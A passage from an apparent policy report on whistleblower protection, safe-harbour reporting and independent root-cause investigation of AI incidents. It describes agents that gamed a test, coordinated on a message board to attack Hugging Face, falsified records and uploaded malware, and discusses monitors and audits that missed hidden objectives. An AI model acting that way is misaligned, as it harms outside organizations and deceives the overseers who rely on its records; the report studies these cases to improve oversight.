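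Hyundai, whose complaint had led police to search Kim's home in South Korea, also asked NHTSA to deny awards to people convicted by foreign courts. NHTSA limited the exclusion to convictions in US courts, partly so that legal uncertainty wouldn't discourage whistleblowers.

Dey and colleagues found that most whistleblowers had reported internally before they sued. Insiders usually seem to turn to outsiders after managers have ignored them, which delays their outside reports. A company that wants to hear about a fault first can therefore do more by acting on its staff's warnings than by lobbying for a waiting period before they can report outside.

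### Protection for AI staff

AI companies have tried to restrict what their staff can say. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares had made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the company said it would not enforce the terms or take back anyone's shares.

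In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them involved none. These laws may therefore not protect an employee who reveals that a model's dangerous behavior came from training that rewarded shortcuts, since such training is legal and, without a reporting duty, so is keeping quiet about it.

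California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report some incidents and protects some insiders who come forward. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

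The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who designed a training reward might not qualify. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The researcher in the clinic case probably has the right kind of job but would struggle to show a danger on that scale. California's general whistleblower law might help more, since it protects employees who report suspected violations of any law, including laws against misleading advertising.

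SB 53 also offers no reward. Adding the vehicle act's formula would not change much, because it rewards whistleblowers only when penalties exceed $1 million, and SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A whistleblower who reported a single violation would get nothing. An employee who can show that a developer misled its investors may do better with the SEC, which already rewards tips about private companies that sell shares. But the developer must have misled investors about something important to them, and the cause of a model's dangerous behavior can matter a great deal for safety without affecting the share price.

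The European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential online channel for reports in November 2025. EU law was due to start protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation on August 2, 2026. The law offers them no reward, and it too depends on there being a breach to report.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill as introduced is broader than SB 53. It would cover employees and contractors, and protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue. The bill offers no reward for reporting either.

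### Could an AI employee prove a hidden cause?

No employee is publicly known to have reported a cause that the developer had withheld in any of the six AI incidents described earlier. The nearest examples are anonymous remarks to journalists about the timing and damage of the Hugging Face and Meta incidents, not their causes. OpenAI's staff discussed training at Black Hat, but they were speaking for the company.

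Insiders' silence is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. An insider may have gone to an authority in confidence. It has also been less than five months since the Hugging Face attack, and Kim went to NHTSA 11 months after Hyundai's first recall.

An AI employee who wanted to follow Kim's example would face three difficulties. The first is that few people at a developer can see both the training records and the incident logs, so the company could probably work out who had talked. When Ford suggested that an internal system that keeps names confidential should count as protection against retaliation, NHTSA answered that the information itself can reveal who provided it.

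Developers also guard training data and methods as trade secrets, and Hyundai accused Kim of leaking trade secrets. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It may not protect an employee who copies reward records to show that a lawful training method was dangerous.

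Finally, much of an AI employee's pay may be in shares. Suppose a researcher holds $5 million of stock and expects a candid report to cut the company's value by 10 percent. Speaking up would cost the researcher $500,000 even without retaliation, and a researcher who was fired could also lose shares not yet earned. The researcher would be protected from some of these losses but, unlike Kim, would have no possible reward to offset the rest.

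However, an insider does not need to prove the cause alone, because it can be enough to tell an authority with subpoena power that a document exists, who wrote it and who received it. Kim gave NHTSA documents and explained how Hyundai's Korean parent made recall decisions, which helped the regulator decide what to investigate. In the clinic case, the researcher could describe the overridden memo in one phone call.

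The training fault would be harder for an insider to report. Kim could cite an analysis his team had already done. On July 21, 2026, an OpenAI employee could have told the authorities about the June 27 alert, which was in the company's records, but could not have shown that training had rewarded cheating across millions of attempts, because a later review established that. If a developer never does such a review, its staff may suspect the cause but have no finding to disclose.

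## Does legal protection make reports more truthful?

Developers might be more willing to review their training, and their engineers more frank about the results, if nobody could use the review against them. Lawmakers have offered this kind of protection in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. There is fairly good evidence that people file more reports when they feel safe, but much less evidence that those reports are right about the cause.

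### Two protections in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident a few weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting program in 1975. It chose the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports.

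NASA removes whatever could identify the people in a report. It sends the reporter back a time-stamped slip as proof of filing and keeps no copy. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
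- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

The program does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards any such report to the authorities with the sender's name attached. Under these rules, the engineer in the clinic case who left a connection open could have claimed the waiver only if the agent had done no harm. The managers who overrode the memo could not have claimed it, because they acted deliberately.

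After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and determines a probable cause. A different protection, the federal statute 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), keeps the Board's report out of damages suits. The Board's regulation, eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, distinguishes that report from the investigators' factual reports, which litigants may use. A victim's family therefore can't show a jury the Board's opinion that poor maintenance caused a crash, but it can present the measurements of the broken part and pay its own expert to explain them.

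Lawyers still argue over which parts of an NTSB report count as factual. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible. The court struck the report anyway, and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

### Hospitals and hacked companies

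The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send their analyses of errors to specialist organizations that study them. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain or use material that a hospital prepares for this purpose. They can still get the patient's chart, and a hospital can't make an ordinary record secret by sending a copy to one of these organizations.

The difficult cases involve documents with two purposes. Florida's voters had given patients a right to see records of medical errors, and a Florida hospital argued that the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act overrode that right. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the act did not cover reports that state law already required the hospital to keep. Capital One lost protection for its data breach report for a similar reason, since it would have needed much the same report anyway.

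In England, the protection covers what staff tell an outside investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body. It interviews them in what officials call a "safe space," which means it may not pass on what they say, with limited exceptions such as a High Court order. It publishes its findings without assigning blame, and courts generally can't use the published report to decide liability. Hospitals still have a separate duty to tell patients when something has gone wrong.

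In cybersecurity, a 2015 US law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing the technical signs of an attack, such as the address it came from or the flaw it exploited, but not from lawsuits over the breach itself. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents, and it bars anyone from demanding the report in discovery or using it as evidence. The same protection covers drafts written solely to prepare the report, but not the server logs. Of these schemes, the 2022 law is probably the easiest to copy for AI developers, since it covers a company's account of its own failure.

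### More reports, but of what?

NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. But the agency does not verify them, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Because people choose whether to report, no one can calculate from the reports how often a problem occurs.

Self-interest affects which mistakes pilots report. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, legal guidance from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that pilots often file to get the waiver. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake therefore has a much stronger reason to report it than one whose mistake went unnoticed, so the database probably overrepresents errors that other people notice.

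Pilots who file for the waiver have little reason to lie about the cause, because the FAA never reads a version of the report that names them. But they also have little reason to be thorough, since a careless report filed on the ninth day gets the same waiver as a careful one.

Denmark is the most cited success. In 2001 it promised aviation staff confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, again excluding accidents. Air traffic control reports rose from 15 in the year before to 980 in the first year, according to GAIN Working Group E, part of an international aviation safety network. Reports of two aircraft coming too close together, a serious and well-defined kind of event, rose only about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports concerned things that controllers had not previously reported.

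Denmark also made it illegal not to report, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from immunity. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), reports of operational problems in flight rose by more than 75 percent, much less than reports from controllers did. The new reports were still useful because they revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authorities acted on them.

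Prosecution can discourage people from reporting even when it ends without a penalty. In 1998 a Delta airliner at Amsterdam abandoned its takeoff when the pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' incident reports then fell by half, according to Moxon, who covered the case for FlightGlobal.

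In Denmark, investigators learned of close approaches because controllers had immunity for reporting them, and they could check the controllers' accounts against radar and voice recordings. None of these figures measures whether people reported causes more accurately.

Other industries have copied the aviation model with less success. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railroads, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. They also cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from legal discovery. The survey measured what physicians expect to do, and physicians would benefit from that protection.

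Legal protection may not be the main influence on how much information organizations share. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of threat indicators shared through the US government's automated system fell by more than 90 percent, although the liability protection had not changed. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general attributed most of the fall to one large contributor that had stopped sharing.

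### What Michigan's hospitals found

In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began to conduct its own investigations into claims of medical error, admit fault where it found any, and offer to pay. When it found no error, it explained why and defended against the claim. The program gave the hospitals no legal protection, so it tested the assumption behind such protection that admitting a damaging cause is expensive.

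Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010).

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| New lawsuits a month, on the same basis | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
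| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Total liability costs fell by 59 percent as a share of the hospitals' revenue. Nearly all the improvement was in lawsuits, and the rate of claims that never became lawsuits did not change significantly.

These are large effects, but the study had no comparison group. Michigan had capped some damages in 1994, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. From 2003 to 2008, the hospitals' costs were about 39 percent below their own actuaries' forecast. That is some evidence that the program helped, though it is much weaker than a comparison with a similar hospital without the program. Several of the authors worked for the health system, including one in its risk management department.

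The setting was also unusually favorable. The health system employed nearly all its doctors and owned its insurer. It usually settled in its own name, so a doctor who admitted a mistake seldom appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. Plaintiffs could sue the university itself only in a court without juries.

Paid claims may have fallen because the hospitals injured fewer patients, or because an honest explanation satisfied some patients who would otherwise have claimed. The study acknowledges that the fall may also raise doubts about whether the hospitals disclosed every error. It could not separate claims that began with a disclosure from claims that patients brought on their own.

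Staff reported 15,650 incidents under the program in the 2008 fiscal year, up from 2,660 in 2001. But reports had already risen sevenfold between 1998 and 2000, before the hospitals changed their policy, so something else was encouraging staff to report.

A better-designed study found smaller effects. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar program with hospitals that had not. The trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four. Most other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of them. These results support the conclusion that hospitals can be candid without losing money, but they are weaker evidence that candor saves money.

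One reason is that most disclosures in Massachusetts cost nothing. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues found in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution Programs* that 91 percent of the events did not meet the criteria for compensation. The median payment for the rest was $75,000, and 5 percent of events led to a claim or lawsuit. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, experts caution that nobody has yet shown that such programs make patients safer.

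A legal duty to disclose seems to have done less than Michigan's voluntary program. Pennsylvania adopted such a duty in 2002, and the number of claims per 1,000 admissions did not change, according to a summary in *Breaking the Silence*, an article on nurses in Saudi Arabia. Claims in which the hospital had disclosed the error settled for much more than the others, especially when the injury was severe. This may be because hospitals were more likely to disclose the worst errors.

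All of this may be less reassuring for an AI developer, because an admission about training, as in the clinic case, could help many customers sue, while a surgeon's admission of leaving a sponge inside a patient helps only that patient.

### Protecting the words but not the facts

Thirty-nine US states and the District of Columbia have tried a very narrow legal protection that keeps a doctor's apology out of a malpractice trial. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that these laws made little difference to surgeons but increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment for other doctors. Advisory Board (2019) puts the increase in the probability of a lawsuit at 46 percent.

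The likely explanation is that an apology can alert a patient to an error. A patient usually knows when an operation has gone wrong but may never suspect a missed diagnosis. After the apology, the patient can look for other evidence, which the law does not exclude from court.

The findings conflict, however. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarizes an earlier analysis by Ho and Liu, who found that malpractice payments were about $32,000, or 13 percent, lower in states with apology laws. They studied only cases that ended in a payment, so the data would not show a rise in lawsuits that patients lost.

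The same mechanism would limit the value of evidentiary protection to a developer. In the earlier example, the memo raised the patients' chance of winning $10 million from 30 to 90 percent, so candor cost the developer an expected $6 million. Suppose a new law makes the developer's analysis inadmissible, and the developer publishes it. The patients' lawyers would then know which records to demand and whom to question. They might have an 80 percent chance of winning without showing the jury the analysis, in which case candor would still cost the developer an expected $5 million.

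The law could save the developer the other $5 million by keeping the analysis secret as well. But then the customers and competitors who need the explanation wouldn't get it.

### The reports surgeons could not see

US regulators have already tried secrecy on a large scale. Medical device makers normally send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a report on each serious malfunction, and the FDA publishes it. From the late 1990s, the agency let some companies instead file periodic summaries of well-known problems, in a database that the public could not search. This arrangement, called alternative summary reporting, was meant to reduce paperwork and did not limit anyone's liability.

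In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had put at least 1.1 million incidents into the hidden database since 2016. In 2016 the public database contained 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public records would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released about 5.7 million old reports.

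The companies may have told the FDA the truth in all of those reports, but that doesn't protect a product's users if the regulator neither publishes the information nor acts on it. NASA and Denmark handled this better by publishing what the reports showed while hiding who made them.

### Who pays for the protection?

Aviation gives little support to the objection that legal protection deprives injured people of compensation and makes companies careless, mainly because its protections are so narrow. NASA's waiver covers fines and suspensions, neither of which compensates victims. The NTSB rule keeps the board's opinion out of lawsuits but still allows the underlying evidence, and families of crash victims routinely sue airlines and manufacturers.

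The objection would apply fully to immunity from damages. There is also some evidence that reporting to an authority that can punish them makes companies more careful. Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10 percent when states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general.

Protecting the analysis while leaving the facts available mostly works in aviation, but it would work less well in AI. An expert hired by a victim's family can examine a broken fan blade and reach an independent conclusion. The comparable facts in the Hugging Face case are the records of millions of training attempts, and OpenAI found the rise in cheating only after reviewing them. If the law protected that review, injured people would have a right to the raw records but might have to spend millions of dollars to find out what they meant.

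A court could reduce the problem by treating some results of a review as facts. The number of attempts in which a model cheated is a measurement, even though it takes analysis to get, while the claim that rewards caused the cheating is an opinion. Developers' lawyers would surely dispute the boundary, as the parties did in the helicopter case.

### From pilots to product makers

Pilots and nurses report mistakes they made while using equipment someone else designed. They can lose a license or a job, and a pilot may die in the next accident. An AI developer designs the system, decides when to sell it and profits from the sale. Waiving penalties for a developer could therefore excuse a decision that made it money, whereas a pilot who is spared a modest penalty for a slip had little to gain from it.

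Confidentiality helped pilots speak frankly about the Boeing 737 MAX, but its manufacturer was less forthcoming. After the first of the aircraft's two fatal crashes, in October 2018, several American pilots used NASA's system to complain about it. One called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient." Boeing had designed the flight-control software involved in both crashes. It took a criminal investigation for the company to admit, in a 2021 deferred prosecution agreement, that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about that software.

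Wei and Heim give other reasons to doubt that the aviation model suits AI. Competition makes developers reluctant to share details of their models and training. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs depend on labor unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Cooperation as close as that between the FAA and airlines could let AI companies capture their regulator.

The aviation model would fit individual employees better. An on-call engineer who saw the June 27 alert at OpenAI, and advised that the run could continue, was in a similar position to a controller who misjudged a gap between two aircraft. If that engineer could have reported the event to an outside body within ten days without risking a penalty, the body might have learned about the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. But the government does not license AI engineers, so it has no license suspension to waive.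 The engineer would need protection against punishment by the employer, which NASA's waiver does not provide.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide for AI engineers than for pilots. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, and a report about a confusing runway sign is still useful without the pilot's name or flight number. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a useful report of a training fault has to describe the task, the reward and what the model did. Those details could identify both the company and the engineer.

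## Can outsiders check a stated cause of AI behavior?

Penalties for false reports, and legal protection that developers lose if they lie, work only if someone outside the company can tell a true explanation from a false one. A developer who says that training reinforced a behavior is making two claims. The first is that the model did similar things during training and earned high scores for them, which the training records can confirm. The second is that the model would have behaved better without those scores, but nobody has trained that version of the model.

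### Searching the training records

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts an enormous number of tasks, and the developer can keep a transcript and a score for each attempt. To test the explanation in the clinic case, an investigator would search the transcripts for earlier agents that left their sandboxes, then check their scores. OpenAI did this kind of search after the Hugging Face attack.

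A developer's search can easily miss incidents, and an outsider who rechecks only the same transcripts will miss them too. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In its September alignment assessment, Anthropic disclosed that the scan had left out a group of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. It discovered these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

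Training data can also cause a behavior without containing any example of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This happened only when both models started from the same underlying model, but developers often train new models on the output of closely related ones. An investigator who searched such data for the bad behavior would find nothing and might wrongly rule the data out as the cause.

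### Tracking the behavior through a training run

If rewards teach a behavior, it should become more common as training goes on. OpenAI found such a rise in cheating. Anthropic looked for a similar rise in the motivated reasoning it had described in August and now calls biased reasoning. It found examples in its training runs but no increase over time, which suggested that its training tasks did not directly encourage this reasoning. It did not find a definitive root cause.

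Either inference could be wrong. A model may cheat more as training goes on simply because it has become better at finding ways to cheat. A flat rate may mean the habit came from an earlier stage of training. The evidence is stronger if the behavior starts to rise soon after a particular batch of tasks enters the run, but an outsider can see that only with the dates and the list of tasks.

### Rerunning the model

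An investigator with access to the model can change one piece of evidence in the original transcript, rerun the model from that point, and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository during a security test. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

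Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. If that belief explained the attack, signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make those signs clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had known its target was real, attacked much less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

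These experiments undermined part of Anthropic's July explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the incident because it too accepted the reasoning.

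Rerunning a model shows what it responds to, but not how training produced those responses. The model may also notice that the rerun is artificial. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real environment.

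The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for this kind of follow-up, which it calls model forensics. A harmful action doesn't prove that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes, and researchers who have looked closely at alarming behavior have mostly found benign explanations. An outside check can therefore confirm a developer's stated cause as well as disprove it.

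### Removing the data and training again

The most direct test of a root cause is to remove the suspect tasks, retrain the model and see whether the behavior disappears. Researchers call this an ablation.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The code was equally insecure in both sets, so an investigator who only searched the data for bad code would have blamed the code alone and missed the role of the user's request.

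Anthropic's August experiment added flawed tasks rather than removing them, so it could not show that the July incidents depended on such tasks. In September, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. This is useful evidence about a remedy, but more training could reduce biased reasoning even if too little training had not caused it.

Retraining a large model is expensive, so investigators will usually repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, and the resulting model may behave differently from the original. Results also vary between training runs. Suppose a model cheats on 12 percent of tasks, and a version trained without the suspect data cheats on 9 percent. If two runs on identical data can differ by three points, one retraining can't show whether the suspect data contributed to the cheating. And if either of two groups of tasks is enough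 to teach a shortcut, the model will still learn it when only one group is removed, so an investigator who tests the groups one at a time will wrongly rule out both.

### Asking the staff

Interviews with engineers are often the best way to learn why they designed a reward as they did and what they had noticed beforehand. They are weaker evidence of why the model acted as it did, because an engineer's explanation is a hypothesis like anyone else's. Staff may also be guarded when their employer expects a lawsuit.

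Still, talking with a developer's staff can reveal a possible cause that no transcript would suggest. An OpenAI researcher told the outside investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This training might explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. The investigators reported the idea but could not pursue it because it was outside their agreed scope.

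### Planted flaws

Researchers can test whether outsiders are able to find the cause of a model's behavior by planting a flaw in a model and asking them to find it. Investigations of real incidents can't be graded this way, because nobody knows the right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the errors of a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, and four teams investigated it without being told the flaw. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

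Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the same problem in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. The agent solved it in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when the researchers pooled findings from many attempts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a current agent would probably do better.

Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the problem was in some ways easier than a real incident, because the flaw had one deliberate cause and the training data included documents describing it. But the difference in access still matters, because customers, journalists and most regulators can only query a developer's model from outside, as the unsuccessful team did.

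### METR's proposal

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents in which AI agents deliberately act against their users' intentions. It had already cataloged 44 of them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations.

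Some of the questions METR wants investigators to ask are about the behavior itself, such as which models took part, whether they deceived anyone, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The rest are about the root cause, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned repairs would fix the cause.

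For this it asks that outsiders be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior;
- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers to count similar events.

It also recommends ablations for the most thorough investigations. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could make the basic facts public sooner.

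### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on terms the next day. The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Their report lists seven questions they had permission to answer. Six resembled questions about behavior in METR's proposal. The scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the planned repairs would work.

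OpenAI requested the seventh question, which was whether ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had contributed to the behavior. The question was reasonable, and the answer was yes. But it was the only question about what caused the behavior, and it concerned the test rather than the training, which was the more damaging cause for OpenAI.

The agreed period began on June 26, but nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 to 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the inquiry as limited to those dates. The investigators saw one transcript from before July 7. OpenAI told them that replacing a server on July 6 had erased the messages agents had left on it.

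The investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This decision may have been a sensible safety precaution, but it prevented the kind of experiment that had changed Anthropic's account, even though the model still existed.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 extracts of the models' reasoning directly, so they paraphrased others. They stated that, apart from this limit and any removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company.

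The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits but paid no fee. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to make clear that an agent's misleading message to Hugging Face was deceptive. The investigators needed AI to read the material in six days, but they could not rule out that their AI assistants had lied to them.

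### Good evidence about behavior, little about training

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them took part. To check whether OpenAI had given them enough data, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity.

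At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained records that the agents had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but better falsification would have been harder to notice. Investigators therefore have to consider whether an AI system has altered the records they use to explain its behavior.

The report also describes some of the conditions that led to the attack. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs could not be broken into by the intended route, which encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. A shared server let them find one another. But these conditions do not explain why the models responded by attacking another company.

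OpenAI said the cause was training that had rewarded similar behavior. METR and Redwood did not check this explanation. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming the company's claims was outside the scope of their assessment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. Because the two reports appeared on the same day, a casual reader could easily assume that METR and Redwood had endorsed OpenAI's account of the training.

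### Was it independent?

Critics argued that the investigation was not independent because OpenAI chose the questions, supplied the evidence and could redact the result. They added that METR and Redwood would need the company's goodwill to investigate its next incident. The critics are right if independence means that the company controls none of these things.

Defenders replied that access had widened during the work. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts and told OpenAI what was missing. OpenAI invited them back twice, in early and mid-August, and on the last visit gave them a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It also raised their data-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators called OpenAI's staff forthcoming, and they published a finding about the agents' motives that differed from the company's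 July account.

All of that improved the evidence on behavior, but it did not extend the inquiry to training. METR also acknowledged in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but an investigator with legal powers would feel much less of that pressure.

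### Wider access at Anthropic

METR obtained better terms at Anthropic. Their September agreement covers the four incidents, gives METR transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. The fourth incident was discovered only because Anthropic was preparing evidence for METR, so preparing for an outside inquiry led to a correction of the public record before METR reported anything.

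In October Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team access close to that of its own employees. The team works in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that evaluators hold no equity in the company. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

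According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, model architecture and material covered by attorney-client privilege. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are a large improvement on OpenAI's. However, Anthropic could use the privilege exception to keep an important analysis of causes out of the published text if its lawyers had directed that analysis.

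An earlier METR review of Anthropic shows how much private evidence can matter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms and relied only on the company's internal version of its August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, but they found its case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

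METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. Readers of METR's review still can't examine the examples and have to trust METR's judgment of them.

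With more data, METR has also disagreed with Anthropic on a specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither review was an attempt to find the cause of an incident, so they are evidence of what access can reveal, not of how well METR can trace a behavior to training.

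Sometimes an outsider has evidence of the behavior from the start. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running its own tests of Mythos 5 when the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The institute published its findings on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. Anthropic could not have hidden the behavior, but explaining it still required training records that Anthropic held.

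### How accident investigators work with companies

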